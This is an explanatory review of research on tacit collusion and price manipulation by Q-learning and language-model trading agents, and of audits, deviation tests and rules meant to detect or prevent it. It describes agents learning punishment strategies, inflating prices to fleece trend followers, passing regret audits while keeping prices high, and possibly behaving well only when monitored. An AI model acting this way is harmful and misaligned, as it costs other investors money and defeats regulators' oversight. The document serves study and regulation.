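The research began with ordinary sellers rather than traders. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and three co-authors simulated firms that set their prices by Q-learning. Although the firms could not communicate and were not programmed to cooperate, they learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish any firm that undercut the others. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on trading, describes this kind of tacit collusion as the leading concern about learning agents in financial markets.

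### One step of Q-learning

A Q-learning agent stores its running estimates in a table, with a row for every situation (a state) and a column for every action. Each entry, or Q-value, counts both the immediate profit and later profits. After every action the agent updates one entry:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next state)

The learning rate, α, sets how much weight the agent gives the latest result. The discount factor, ρ, sets how much the agent values future profit compared with profit today.

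Suppose α is 0.01 and ρ is 0.95. The agent estimates that buying 3,000 shares in the current state is worth $34,000 in the long run. It buys them, makes $1,800, and reaches a state whose best entry is $35,000. This result implies a value of 1,800 + 0.95 × 35,000 = $35,050, so the entry becomes 0.99 × 34,000 + 0.01 × 35,050 = $34,010.50. The implied value was $1,050 above the old estimate, but the estimate rose by only $10.50.

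The agent usually picks the action with the highest entry, but sometimes explores by picking one at random. It explores almost all the time at first, but the chance of exploring shrinks towards zero.

### A market with two informed speculators

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied the same question in financial markets instead of shops. In each period of their simulation, everyone trades a new asset that expires when the period ends, like an option on its last day.

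| Participant | What it does |
|:---|:---|
| Speculators, usually two | Know exactly what the asset will pay, and choose how much to buy or sell |
| Noise trader | Buys or sells a random amount |
| Information-insensitive investors | Buy when the price is below the asset's average value and sell when it is above |
| Market maker | Sees the combined orders of the speculators and the noise trader, sets the price, and takes whatever is left over |

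Q-learning agents play the speculators. Each one sees the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price, but never the other's orders.

A speculator who knows that the asset is cheap wants to buy, but buying pushes the price up for both speculators. If there are I speculators and each share they buy raises the price by λ, the two benchmarks for each speculator's order are:

competitive order = (value − average value) / ((I + 1) × λ)

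cartel order = (value − average value) / (2 × I × λ)

In this invented example, the asset is worth $30 on average but will pay $31.20 today, and every 100 shares the two speculators buy raises the price by one cent.

| | Shares bought | Price | Profit |
|:---|:---|---:|:---|
| Both compete | 4,000 each | $30.80 | $1,600 each |
| Both act as a cartel | 3,000 each | $30.60 | $1,800 each |
| One breaks ranks | 4,500 and 3,000 | $30.75 | $2,025 and $1,350 |

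When both compete, neither can earn more by changing only its own order. As a cartel they both earn more, but each could gain $225 by buying 4,500 shares while the other held back. Dou and colleagues score the agents by how far they get from competition to a cartel:

score = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

### Learning to punish large price moves

With little noise and many information-insensitive investors, the average score was about 0.75, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. In the example, each speculator would earn $1,750 instead of $1,600.

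The agents in effect learned a price-trigger strategy, holding back until the price moved too far and then trading aggressively. They learned it in stages. While they were all exploring, large orders looked best because they earned the most against rivals that traded at random. As exploration declined, all the agents placed large orders, their profits fell, and so did the estimated value of large orders. Eventually, small orders had the higher estimated value in states where the last price had moved only moderately. Small orders kept the next price move moderate too, so the agents stayed in those states and kept earning more. After a large price move, large orders still had the highest estimated value.

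Dou and colleagues forced one trained agent to place a larger order for a single period. That agent earned more and the other earned less. In the next period, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. The researchers also moved the price with unexpected noise orders. The agents ignored a tiny shock but reacted to three larger ones with similar force, although neither agent had deviated from its usual trading. The reaction came mostly in the first period after the shock and was much weaker in the second.

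The strongest evidence came from withholding the previous price from the agents. They could then no longer tell whether anyone had traded aggressively, and the score fell to zero.

### Discarding good strategies after bad luck

When the noise trader's orders were much larger, the agents also made excess profits, but they did so because of an error in how they learned, without any punishment.

If the noise trader happens to buy at the same time as a speculator, the price jumps and the speculator can lose heavily, especially on a large order. The speculator then lowers its estimate of how profitable that order size is and stops choosing it, so it never discovers that the loss was bad luck. If the noise trader sells instead, the speculator makes an unusually large profit and raises its estimate. It then keeps choosing that size, and later results bring the estimate back down. Because the agents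 correct only the estimates that were too high, they discard large orders too readily, a bias that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning.

Each agent would earn more by trading more, but they all benefit because they all make the same mistake of trading too little. When one agent was forced to place a larger order, it earned more at the other's expense. In the next period it returned to its usual order, and the other agent did not react.

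| | Price trigger | Over-pruning |
|:---|:---|:---|
| Where it appeared | Little noise and many information-insensitive investors | Much noise, or few such investors |
| Response when one agent traded more | Aggressive trading in the next period | None |
| Effect of more noise on the score | Lower | Higher |
| Effect of valuing future profit more | Higher | Almost none |
| Effect of more speculators | Lower, from four upwards | Lower |

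A surveillance team that searched only for retaliation would therefore miss over-pruning. Dou and colleagues also warn that limiting an agent's memory might stop price triggers but make over-pruning worse.

### The cost to other traders

The more the agents coordinated, the less their trading revealed about the asset's value. In the invented example, the asset will pay $31.20. The price reaches $30.80 when the agents compete but only $30.60 when they act as a cartel, so the pricing error grows from 40 cents to 60 cents.

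Dou and colleagues measure how informative prices are by dividing the variance of the speculators' orders by the variance of the noise trader's orders. If both speculators cut their orders from 4,000 shares to 3,500, their profits rise by 9% but this measure falls by 23%. A gain in profit can therefore come with a much larger loss of price informativeness. Liquidity also fell as coordination increased, so the market maker had to absorb more of each additional noise order.

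In the low-noise market, each speculator earned about 54 units per period, nearly all from the information-insensitive investors, who lost about 108. Dou and colleagues suggest that such investors resemble retail traders who follow price charts, or pension funds that hold options as insurance. These investors would have lost most of that money even without coordination, because the speculators were better informed. If coordination raised profits by about 10%, it accounts for roughly 5 of each speculator's 54 units. With more noise, the speculators earned about the same, but about 20 of the 108 units came from the noise trader.

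### Agents that inflate a price together

Those agents could react only to the previous period. In a second study, the same three researchers gave their agents planning modules, which estimate how a trade today will change the market later. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market that also contains trend followers, who buy after the price rises and sell after it falls, and arbitrageurs with limited means to correct mispricing.

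The agents learned to exploit the trend followers. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein describes both studies and shows how the agents respond to good news about an asset. They buy heavily at the same time, pushing the price above the asset's new value. Trend followers join in, and the agents then sell until the price returns to that value. If the value rises from $30 to $31 and the price overshoots to $32, a trend follower who buys at $32 loses $1 a share. The agents can also do the reverse by driving a price too low.

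This is harder to coordinate than restrained trading. Once the price is far too high, each agent does best by selling before the others, which could end the scheme early. If the price never rises far, the agents have little way to punish one that didn't join in. According to Dou, they overcame both problems without communicating, by using more elaborate price triggers.

The scheme needs many trend followers, and real ones might stop following trends after losing money a few times. The scheme would also be hard to recognise in trading records. An investigator would see several unrelated accounts buy on good news and sell later, as honest investors often do. The investigator would need to know what the asset was worth to show that these accounts had pushed the price too high. A simulation records that value, but the value of an ordinary stock is a matter of opinion.

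### Language models with the same prompt and different beliefs

Language-model agents can learn to coordinate much faster than Q-learning agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two competing language-model pricing agents that put a high value on future profit settled into sustained collusion after an average of 195 rounds. Nandi and colleagues' language-model traders made one decision a minute, and at that pace 195 rounds would take just over three hours. But the colluding agents were selling goods, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about trading. Fish and colleagues had already found in 2024 that language-model pricing agents could learn to collude.

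*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, found a case in which language models coordinated badly. It simulated a mutual fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom had to choose between withdrawing $1 now and staying invested. The fund had to sell $1.25 of its investments to pay out each $1, so each withdrawal made staying less attractive.

The return from staying also depends on the strength of the fund's investments, on a scale from 0 to 1. At a strength of 0.6, staying pays $1.20 if nobody leaves, but about $0.79 if the other 29 investors all leave. At strengths between about 0.5 and 0.77, an investor's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do.

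Q-learning investors all switched from leaving to staying at the same point within this range. Some language-model investors left while others stayed, even though all were separate copies of DeepSeek's R1 with the same prompt. Anand and colleagues found in the copies' written reasoning that they had made different predictions about what the others would do. The copies coordinated much better when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's strength, which helped them make similar predictions.

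The Q-learning investors had a different weakness. When the fund could default, they often left even when staying was better on average. They had learned to avoid staying after a few bad outcomes, much as the simulated speculators had learned from noise to avoid large orders. This time the error cost them money, so it was not a strategy for joint profit.

These results are somewhat reassuring about retail accounts that run on the same few models, because identical models do not necessarily make identical choices. However, the language-model investors made a single decision with no history, while the pricing agents had many rounds to adapt to each other. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* points out that agents built on the same model may also share mistakes. A market can absorb many small, independent errors, but shared errors all push the price in the same direction.

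The written reasoning could also help an investigator, because it may record what a model expected its rivals to do.

### The sceptics' case

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion", arguing that it means a secret agreement and that Dou and colleagues themselves rule out any agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour, as agents earning more than they would under competition while each could make a quick gain at the others' expense. They acknowledge that over-pruning may not count as collusion in Calvano and his co-authors' sense. Brown's objection matters for the law, but the name given to the behaviour doesn't change the prices other traders face.

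The length of training is a more practical problem. Each agent's table has 46,500 entries, and the agent updates only one per period. The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one decision per second during American trading hours, they would need between three and more than 8,000 years.

Trading firms can avoid the wait by training agents in simulated markets. Dou and colleagues needed at most six hours per experiment on 400 processor cores. But their agents learned by trading against each other, whereas competing firms would normally train theirs separately. The experiments do not show whether separately trained agents would coordinate once they began trading in the same market.

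Much of the delay occurs because Q-learning estimates the value of every action in every state separately, as *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) explains. Agents also cannot learn to collude while their rivals are choosing at random, because a random rival never punishes anyone. Newer methods can be faster. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, reports that a version of Q-learning with a neural network learned to collude sooner than the basic version, though it earned lower profits. The language-model agents needed only about 195 rounds, so slow training is a weak argument against coordination by learning agents in general.

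A concern that is harder to dismiss is that every speculator in the main trading experiments used the same algorithm with the same settings. When researchers in the pricing literature paired neural-network Q-learning with basic Q-learning, the stronger agent exploited the weaker one instead of colluding with it. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* also reports no sustained collusion between a language-model agent and a Q-learning agent.

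In an earlier version of their paper, Dou and colleagues replied that using the same algorithm helps agents coordinate but is not essential, and that real trading systems often share similar models. They also argued that no speculator would want to adopt a better algorithm, because rivals would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. This second argument assumes that firms would give up an immediate advantage to protect their joint profits, which is itself a kind of tacit coordination. A firm that expected to stay ahead for a few months might well upgrade.

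Dou and colleagues also gave the agents just 15 order sizes to choose from, in a range that extended only slightly beyond the cartel and competitive benchmarks. In the invented example, the range would be 2,900 to 4,100 shares. Two agents that always bought 3,500 shares, the middle of the range, would score 0.75 without learning anything. Agents that picked sizes at random would average nearly 0.7.

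A high score is therefore weak evidence of learned coordination. The price-trigger result has better support because the score fell to zero when the agents could not see the previous price, which a narrow range of order sizes would not explain. The over-pruning result is less certain because agents that had failed to learn the best order size could make similar profits. *Algorithmic collusion* reports that profits fell in pricing experiments when the agents could choose from more finely spaced prices.

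Better exploration could eliminate over-pruning, because an agent that kept testing discarded order sizes would eventually find that some were profitable. A lower learning rate would also help, because each piece of bad luck would count for less. Dou and colleagues found that a higher rate increased the profits from over-pruning, and they accept that more advanced algorithms might disrupt it. They also report that both kinds of coordination survived a broad range of settings. Price triggers should be more durable, because they depend on agents accurately learning what follows a large price move.

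Finally, excess profits should attract competitors. Suppose a third speculator with the same information joins the two in the example's cartel, who each buy 3,000 shares. The newcomer's best order is also 3,000 shares, and each speculator's profit falls to $900. With three speculators, this is the competitive outcome, so the original pair no longer gains anything by limiting their orders.

Dou and colleagues tested up to nine speculators and found that larger groups coordinated less, but did not let new speculators enter when profits rose. Entry is a weaker safeguard against coordination where good information is expensive, because a newcomer would have to know as much about the asset as the existing speculators. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) notes that earlier studies of financial markets typically had fewer than ten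 agents, and often only two to four, while its own model has 100.

### Do the results carry over to real markets?

Goldstein considers the simulations quite credible evidence about real markets because algorithms, unlike people, "do not know the difference between the two". People may behave differently in an experiment because they know it is one.

This deals with only one way an experiment can mislead. A Q-learning agent would apply the same update rule in a real market but face different rivals, a wider choice of orders and customers who can change their behaviour. The pricing experiments suggest that replacing even one rival can prevent collusion. The joint paper is more cautious than Goldstein and describes its results as a proof of concept. It calls for larger models based on market data before anyone estimates the size of the effect.

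The simulations show that learning agents can coordinate without messages or instructions, so an absence of communication does not prove competition. They cannot measure how often such coordination happens on an exchange.

The best-known evidence from a live market comes from German petrol stations. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Assad and colleagues studied the spread of pricing algorithms there in 2023 and found signs of collusion that took a couple of years to develop. A gradual change would be expected if the algorithms were learning, but human sellers have taken about as long to start colluding. Timing alone therefore cannot show whether the software or its owners learned to keep prices high.

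The evidence from financial markets is thinner. Dou and colleagues note that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, and that Gary Gensler, as SEC chair, said high-frequency trading machines were already showing cooperative behaviour without human input. The approval shows that learning software has reached a real exchange, but neither the approval nor Gensler's remark measures coordination. Dou and colleagues also cite research by Chen, Peng and Zhou, who found that AI-driven strategies profit mainly from retail investors who follow price charts. Similar investors lose money in some of the simulations, but a single well-informed program could earn such profits without coordinating.

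Goldstein acknowledges that the main obstacle to a better test is researchers' lack of data on which traders use which algorithms. Without that data, wide and matching quotes from several market makers could mean that they have learned not to undercut one another, face higher costs, or use similar models that respond in the same way to the same news.

If researchers knew when each firm began using a learning agent, they could compare stocks in which all the competing market makers had switched with stocks in which only one had. Wider spreads only in the first group would be good evidence of coordination, provided the stocks were otherwise similar. But firms choose when to adopt new software, and several might do so at once because a stock had become more volatile. Volatility alone would widen the spread, so researchers would also need a comparison group of stocks that had become equally volatile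 while the firms kept their existing software.

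## Testing for coordination when there is no message or intent, 2018-2026

Even if researchers showed that spreads had widened only in stocks where every market maker used learning software, regulators might have nobody to charge. They look for an agreement under American competition law and usually for a state of mind under the law on manipulation, and independent learning agents may have neither.

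### What the law looks for

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition law, bans agreements that restrain trade. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) notes that in 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". Matching prices do not prove an agreement without further evidence, such as the dealers' phone calls in the Nasdaq case.

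The courts have a practical reason for this. In a 1988 case, Judge Stephen Breyer asked how anyone could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". Market makers watch one another's quotes all day, so ordering them to ignore those quotes would make little sense.

Manipulation law has a similar gap when it depends on intent, as the American spoofing ban does. European Union law relies less on intent, since its administrative ban covers orders that are likely to give misleading signals, with a defence for legitimate trading. But Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, considers the European ban too uncertain to deter misconduct by autonomous traders. Azzutti distinguishes cases where a person misuses a trading program from cases where the program learns to manipulate on its own, which leave no obvious culprit.

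### Who should answer for the agent?

One answer is to hold the firm that deployed the agent liable for negligence. A regulator would then have to show that the firm took too little care in choosing, testing or supervising its software, but would not have to show that anyone wanted wide spreads. The best argument for this is that the firm keeps the profit and is the only party that can inspect the agent before it trades. After years of published experiments, the firm would also struggle to claim that coordination was unforeseeable.

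Azzutti proposes several layers of criminal and administrative liability, but lists causation and foreseeability among the obstacles. Coordination makes both harder to prove, because no single agent can keep a spread wide, and an agent that coordinates with its rivals might look competitive when its owner tests it alone. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, also warn that penalties could be unfair to companies that never programmed the behaviour.

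An effects-based rule would instead judge trading by its effects on other people. Azzutti recommends a "harm-centric" definition of manipulation. For collusion, Hartline and colleagues would require every seller's algorithm to pass a statistical test and would treat failure as a violation. The best argument for this approach is that nobody has to establish intent in software, and firms can find out in advance how to comply. The approach is also much narrower than San Francisco's ban on rent-setting software, which Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) criticise in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* for excluding algorithms that would increase competition.

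A penalty based on effects can also influence an agent that has no knowledge of the law. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), a simulated regulator charged language-model sellers for the expected damage from their prices. The charges were highest while prices stayed above the competitive level and shrank as prices fell. But the experimenters could calculate the competitive price, which nobody can do exactly for a real stock.

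The remaining option is to leave the law alone. A firm that reacts sensibly to its rivals may look much like one that coordinates with them, and market makers who fear punishment for a wide spread might stop quoting in risky stocks. Lambin, an economist at ESSEC Business School, also disputes the evidence for collusion, arguing that prices in the simulations rise because the agents learn at the same time, that the apparent punishment is spurious, and that misreading these results has led to misguided policy. But customers pay the same extra cent whatever causes the high prices, and Lambin still wants simpler measures against them.

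Of these options, an effects-based rule deals most directly with unintended harm. It needs a test that can distinguish coordination from high costs, shared news or bad software.

### Would another spread have earned more?

A regret audit checks whether a firm passed up profit that an ordinary competitor would have taken. Regret is the extra profit a trader would have made from the best single choice, given what everyone else did:

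regret = average profit from the best single choice − actual average profit

In this invented example, market makers A and B each choose a spread of one or two ticks every minute, where a tick is one cent. Customers trade 12,000 shares a minute if the best spread is one tick and 10,000 if it is two. They all trade with whichever market maker offers the narrower spread, or divide evenly if the spreads match. A market maker earns half the spread on each share it trades and has no costs.

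| A's profit per minute | B quotes one tick | B quotes two ticks |
|:---|---:|---:|
| A quotes one tick | $30 | $60 |
| A quotes two ticks | $0 | $50 |

If A and B both quote two ticks all day, A makes $50 a minute. It would have made $60 by quoting one tick while B still quoted two, so its regret is $10 a minute. If both quote one tick, A makes $30, but its regret is zero because quoting two ticks would have earned nothing. A firm that keeps passing up $10 a minute may do so because it expects its rival to respond.

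Calibrated regret is stricter. It lets the auditor choose a separate replacement for each spread the firm quoted:

calibrated regret = average profit after the best replacement for each choice − actual average profit

If a firm has only two spreads to choose from and has no regret, it has no calibrated regret either. With a third spread, the two measures can differ. Suppose that in half the minutes customers will trade only at one tick, and A can recognise those minutes. B always quotes three ticks. A quotes one tick in those minutes and three ticks in the rest.

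A makes $60 in the choosy minutes and $75 in the others, for an average of $67.50. No single spread would have averaged more than $60, so A passes the ordinary regret test. But if A had quoted two ticks whenever it quoted three, it would have taken all 10,000 shares and made $100 in those minutes. Its average would have been $80, so its calibrated regret is $12.50. Hartline and colleagues use a similar example with two shops to argue that regulators need the stricter measure.

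### The records an auditor needs

For each decision, the audit requires the price posted, the quantity sold, and the probability that the algorithm would choose each available price. It does not require the source code or the rival's prices. The probabilities let the auditor estimate what other prices would have earned. If A quotes one tick in only 5% of minutes, the auditor gives sales in those minutes 20 times their normal weight. This estimate is right on average but needs a lot of data to be reliable.

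Hartline and colleagues calculate how many decisions are enough:

decisions = 2 × ln(2k² / α) × (k / r)² × (1 / π + 1)²

Here k is the number of prices, α is the chance of error, r is the regret the auditor tolerates as a share of the largest possible profit, and π is the lowest probability with which the firm uses any price. In the two-spread example, the largest possible profit is $120, from selling 12,000 shares at a profit of one cent each. The auditor would need about 10.3 million decisions to pass a regret of $5 and fail one of $10, with a 5% chance of error and each spread used at least 5% of the time. That is about 440 trading days at one decision a second, or 44 at ten a second. A smaller sample might work, but the formula would not guarantee it.

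The original audit also requires firms to try every price sometimes. An honest market maker that prefers one tick would have to quote two ticks in 5% of minutes, at an average cost of $1.50 a minute. The refined 2025 version drops this requirement, but the auditor assumes the worst about any price the firm has not tried. If A had never quoted two ticks, the auditor would assume it could have sold the same 6,000 shares at twice the profit. A would seem to have a regret of $30 even though it was competing, so it would still need to try other prices.

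If a firm's strategy changes slowly, an auditor can estimate how likely the firm is to post each quote by counting its recent quotes. A regret audit might then need only market records, provided they identify the trader. An order book shows the competing quotes, so the auditor could insert a hypothetical narrower quote and check which trades it would have won. The records would not show how many extra customers the narrower quote would have attracted.

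### How prices can stay high after a passed audit

A firm can pass the ordinary regret test while prices stay above the competitive level. Hartline and colleagues proved that one seller can steer another that uses a common type of learning algorithm into high prices for a substantial share of the time. Both sellers earn more than they would under competition while their regret still shrinks towards zero, but a calibrated regret test would flag at least one of them.

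Even the calibrated test can fail if the regulator audits only one firm. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) studied a market in which one seller commits to a no-regret algorithm, calibrated or otherwise, and a second then sets prices to maximise its own profit. The second seller can do well with a fixed mix of prices that never responds to the first, so neither firm threatens the other. Both still profit from prices that were at least about 74% of the monopoly price in the paper's numerical results.

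The second seller would fail an audit that requires low calibrated regret. If every seller passes, prices must settle at a competitive level, so *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) suggests applying this requirement to all learning algorithms in a market. An exchange that tested only its largest market maker would lose the guarantee of competitive prices.

Uncertainty about costs is a more serious weakness when auditing trading. In a simulation by Hartline and colleagues, two Q-learning sellers settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65 when the competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55. One seller's true cost was 0.1, which gave it a regret of about 0.012. An auditor who considered costs up to 0.3 plausible would have estimated its regret at 0.003, so the seller would have passed if the limit were 0.006.

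It takes even less in the market-making example. If A can plausibly claim a cost of 0.15 cents a share, the two-tick spread earns it $42.50 and undercutting B would earn $42, so the regret disappears. A real market maker's costs include losses to better-informed traders, which differ between stocks and have no invoice to check. The auditor would face the same dispute that arose over Nasdaq dealers, about whether they had high costs or little competition.

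High regret also has innocent explanations. A market maker that already holds too many shares may avoid trading on purpose, which an auditor can allow for by comparing minutes in which the firm held similar positions. The software may also be slow or badly tuned. Hartline and colleagues reply that good algorithms are easy to obtain, so regulators can reasonably require firms to use one. That is a fair defence of a rule that every firm knows about in advance, but a poor basis for accusing a firm of collusion, because a firm with bad software can also fail the test.

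### What happens when one agent breaks ranks

In a deviation test, an experimenter forces one agent to compete harder and watches the others. Calvano and colleagues used this test in their 2020 pricing experiments to argue that the agents were really colluding. When they forced one agent to cut its price, its rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

Other researchers have since questioned whether this pattern amounts to punishment. *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) found that agents also started price wars after a rival raised its price, a move no human cartel would want to punish. For *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers, turned off their learning and ran several tests on each pair.

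| Test | Result |
|:---|:---|
| Force one agent to cut its price for one period | The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs |
| Force one agent to raise its price for one period | The rival cut its price in 960 pairs |
| Calculate the most profitable way to deviate against the same rival | Profit rose by an average of 17.5% |
| Pair agents that had trained separately | The collusion score fell from 0.67 to 0.13 |

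On this score, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The one-period cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but this does not show successful deterrence, because a better-planned deviation would have been profitable and the agents had never found it. In about nine pairs out of ten, every possible starting point led back to the same prices, so the return to high prices after a cut is weak evidence of deliberate coordination.

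*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* gives more support to the original interpretation. It found punishment in every run where the agents reached equilibrium play, and the responses were more consistent than in the experiments by Calvano and colleagues. However, it again tested a single price cut chosen to maximise immediate profit. Both results can be right, because a punishment can deter that cut but fail to deter a cleverer plan.

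When Calvano and colleagues matched agents with new partners and let them keep learning, the agents' extra profits fell from 85% of the maximum to about 20% and then partly recovered. This suggests that agents from separate trading firms would not coordinate at first, but might start to if they keep learning.

For market makers, a tester could put all the firms' agents in one simulated market and force one to quote a spread of one tick instead of two for a minute. The others may have an obvious innocent reason to react, which is to keep their customers by matching the narrower spread. If the deviation is a large order, they may also suspect that the trader has news. A competitor who matches a quote or follows news expects to gain from it, whereas punishment costs the punisher money. The tester should therefore check whether the response is profitable in itself and whether it continues after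 the first agent returns to two ticks.

A useful control is to force an agent to widen its spread to three ticks. If the other agents react as they did in the main test, they may be responding to anything unfamiliar. That would not rule out coordination, because the speculators that learned price triggers also reacted to random orders that were not meant as a challenge.

Market records alone can supply only accidental deviations, such as when a software fault makes a market maker narrow its spread. These are rare, and news may arrive at the same time. A proper deviation test requires working copies of several competing firms' agents, which no single firm could provide.

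### Questioning an agent without reading its code

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes a test that requires less access. An auditor queries each frozen agent for the price it would choose after every possible pair of previous prices, then draws an arrow from each pair to the pair that would follow. The resulting map shows where prices would go from any starting point.

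If agents compete, most arrows should lead directly to the competitive price. If they punish deviations, many routes should pass through a low-price state before returning to the high price. In 1,800 pairs of Q-learning sellers, the size of this bottleneck had a correlation of 0.67 with the agents' collusion scores. In the most collusive runs, almost every route typically passed through a single state.

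To use Eschenbaum and Meylahn's test, an auditor needs neither the source code nor an estimate of the competitive price, which avoids the cost problem in regret audits. But a bottleneck can also come from an operational limit or an arbitrary choice in a situation the agents rarely met during training. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results suggest another explanation, that agents may pass through low prices after any disturbance, including a price rise. Eschenbaum and Meylahn say their test should only be used to point investigators to cases worth examining. The test also misses agents that would punish a deviation by competing forever.

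The number of histories an auditor must ask about grows quickly with the number of agents and the length of their memory. Two agents with 15 prices and a memory of one period have 225 possible histories, while three agents that remember two periods have over 11 million. The auditor could not list every possible history for a language-model agent that reads news. The auditor also has to confirm that the agent under test is the one that trades. Hartline and colleagues cite the example of Volkswagen, which hid its diesel cars' true emissions from inspectors.

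Checking which data an agent receives is simpler but less reliable. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, showed that agents can sustain high prices without seeing their rivals' prices. An agent can learn to follow its own price cut with a period of low prices, which makes the cut unprofitable. However, *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) found that when agents update prices at different times, collusion depends strongly on what information they use. Restricting that information might reduce coordination, but an auditor could not assume that the restriction had worked.

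### Do the agents act too much alike?

A similarity test first removes the trading that public information explains. The auditor predicts each agent's orders from the news, recent prices and volatility, then checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. If two agents buy more than predicted at the same times, they may share a model, a data source or a plan.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, tried this on 20 language models from 19 developers. They gave each model three different prompts, creating 60 agents that bid for simulated orders over 200 rounds. The auditor predicted the bids using everything the agents could see about each order. At a low randomness setting, the parts of the bids that the prediction didn't explain had an average correlation of 0.053 between agents running on the same model, and almost none between agents on different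 models.

Shared models can therefore make separate firms act alike without any contact. But a correlation of 0.053 is tiny, and a standard test would need about 2,800 rounds from one pair to have a good chance of detecting it. The correlation also depends on which facts the auditor leaves out. When the prediction used only two of the six facts about each order, the correlation for same-model pairs roughly doubled to 0.110, and different models also appeared slightly related. At higher randomness settings, the correlation disappeared once the auditor used all six facts.

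The correlation between honest traders can be far higher in a real market. Xu and colleagues also examined 77,684 bids in an auction where specialist firms compete to add groups of transactions to the Ethereum blockchain. To keep false alarms at 5% of apparently independent pairs, a similarity test would have to ignore any correlation below 0.81. After they removed pairs that submitted bids at the same moments, and so might share equipment, the threshold was still 0.50, more than nine times the correlation between agents on the same language model. More data would not lower the threshold, because the bidders really did behave alike.

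Similar behavior also doesn't show whether prices are competitive. In the two-tick example, A and B behave identically both when they collude and when they each quote one tick. An auditor would also need evidence of harm, such as wider spreads where all the market makers use the same model. Keppo and colleagues, cited by Xu and colleagues, found that collusion among language-model agents raised prices by about 22%, but by only 7% to 10% when the agents were more varied.

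An auditor can run a basic similarity test on market records that identify traders, but must know which model each firm uses to tell a shared model from a shared plan. Xu and colleagues suggest counting independent decision-makers instead of trying to prove a conspiracy. On one day of the Ethereum auction, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 apparent operators. The market looked as concentrated, on a standard measure, as one with about 15 equal bidders when they counted identities, but as one with only about four when they counted operators. A regulator could likewise count accounts that run on one trading model as a single decision-maker, without accusing their owners of anything.

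### What leniency and monitoring would need

Human cartels often collapse because a member confesses. Under leniency programmes, the first company to report a cartel can escape punishment. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion this way, according to Idowu and colleagues. They examine how such measures might apply to AI agents.

Leniency depends on somebody knowing about the collusion and fearing punishment. A learning agent may have no internal representation of collusion to report. Even if it could report collusion, investigators would need a way to check the claim, because agents might learn to accuse competitors falsely or take turns colluding and confessing for the reward. The threat of later punishment is also weak if the owner can reset the agent or replace it with a slightly altered copy.

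Engineers who noticed that their firm's agents never undercut a particular rival could confess on the firm's behalf in exchange for immunity. But a firm that has broken no law has no use for immunity. Before immunity could encourage firms to report tacit coordination, lawmakers would have to make such coordination illegal based on its effects or create some other liability for it.

Idowu and colleagues describe a scheme by Banerjee that does not require an agent to understand anything. A regulator promises extra revenue to the first agent that cuts its price, but only if the others then cut theirs to punish it. Since an agent can now safely cut its price first, agents should compete from the start and the regulator should never have to pay. In a stock market, the regulator would have to decide whether a rival that narrowed its spread was punishing the first agent or just competing with it.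 The same uncertainty makes deviation tests hard to interpret.

Monitoring should transfer more easily, because software can record far more of its own activity than people do. Idowu and colleagues recommend logging agents' messages, actions and use of memory, and adding random audits so that agents cannot learn to behave well only when they are being checked. An exchange's audit trail already covers orders, but it would also need a lasting identifier for each agent and a record of every change to its model or instructions. Otherwise, an investigator could not tell whether the agent trading in April was the same one that traded in March.

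Monitors also need an idea of what competition would look like, and a market in which every firm has always used learning agents may offer no example. Idowu and colleagues suggest using test agents to disturb a market and see whether coordination survives. This would carry little risk in a simulator. On a live exchange, the test agents' orders could mislead other traders, which is the kind of harm the regulator is trying to detect.

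## Controls and rules for autonomous trading agents, 2010-2026

A pre-trade gate can reject an order before it reaches the market, whereas detectors examine orders afterwards. The gate can therefore prevent harm without anyone having to prove what the trader intended. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires American brokers to run such gates.

### What brokers have to check

The rule covers brokers with direct access to an exchange. Before sending an order, the broker's software must check that the order would not take the customer past a preset credit limit, and that its price and size do not look like mistakes. The broker has to control these checks itself. Before the rule, some brokers let high-speed trading clients send orders under the brokers' names without any checks.

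On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In its first case under the market access rule, the SEC found that Knight lacked an adequate check on orders immediately before they went to the exchange.

Such checks also suit a malfunctioning AI agent. Robinhood says it does not supervise its customers' agents, but any agent's order that reaches an exchange must still pass a broker's checks. An agent that has learned to quote two ticks instead of one is harder to stop this way, because each of its orders is affordable and sensibly priced. Nandi and colleagues point out that the rule also does not require caps on the quantity a trader displays.

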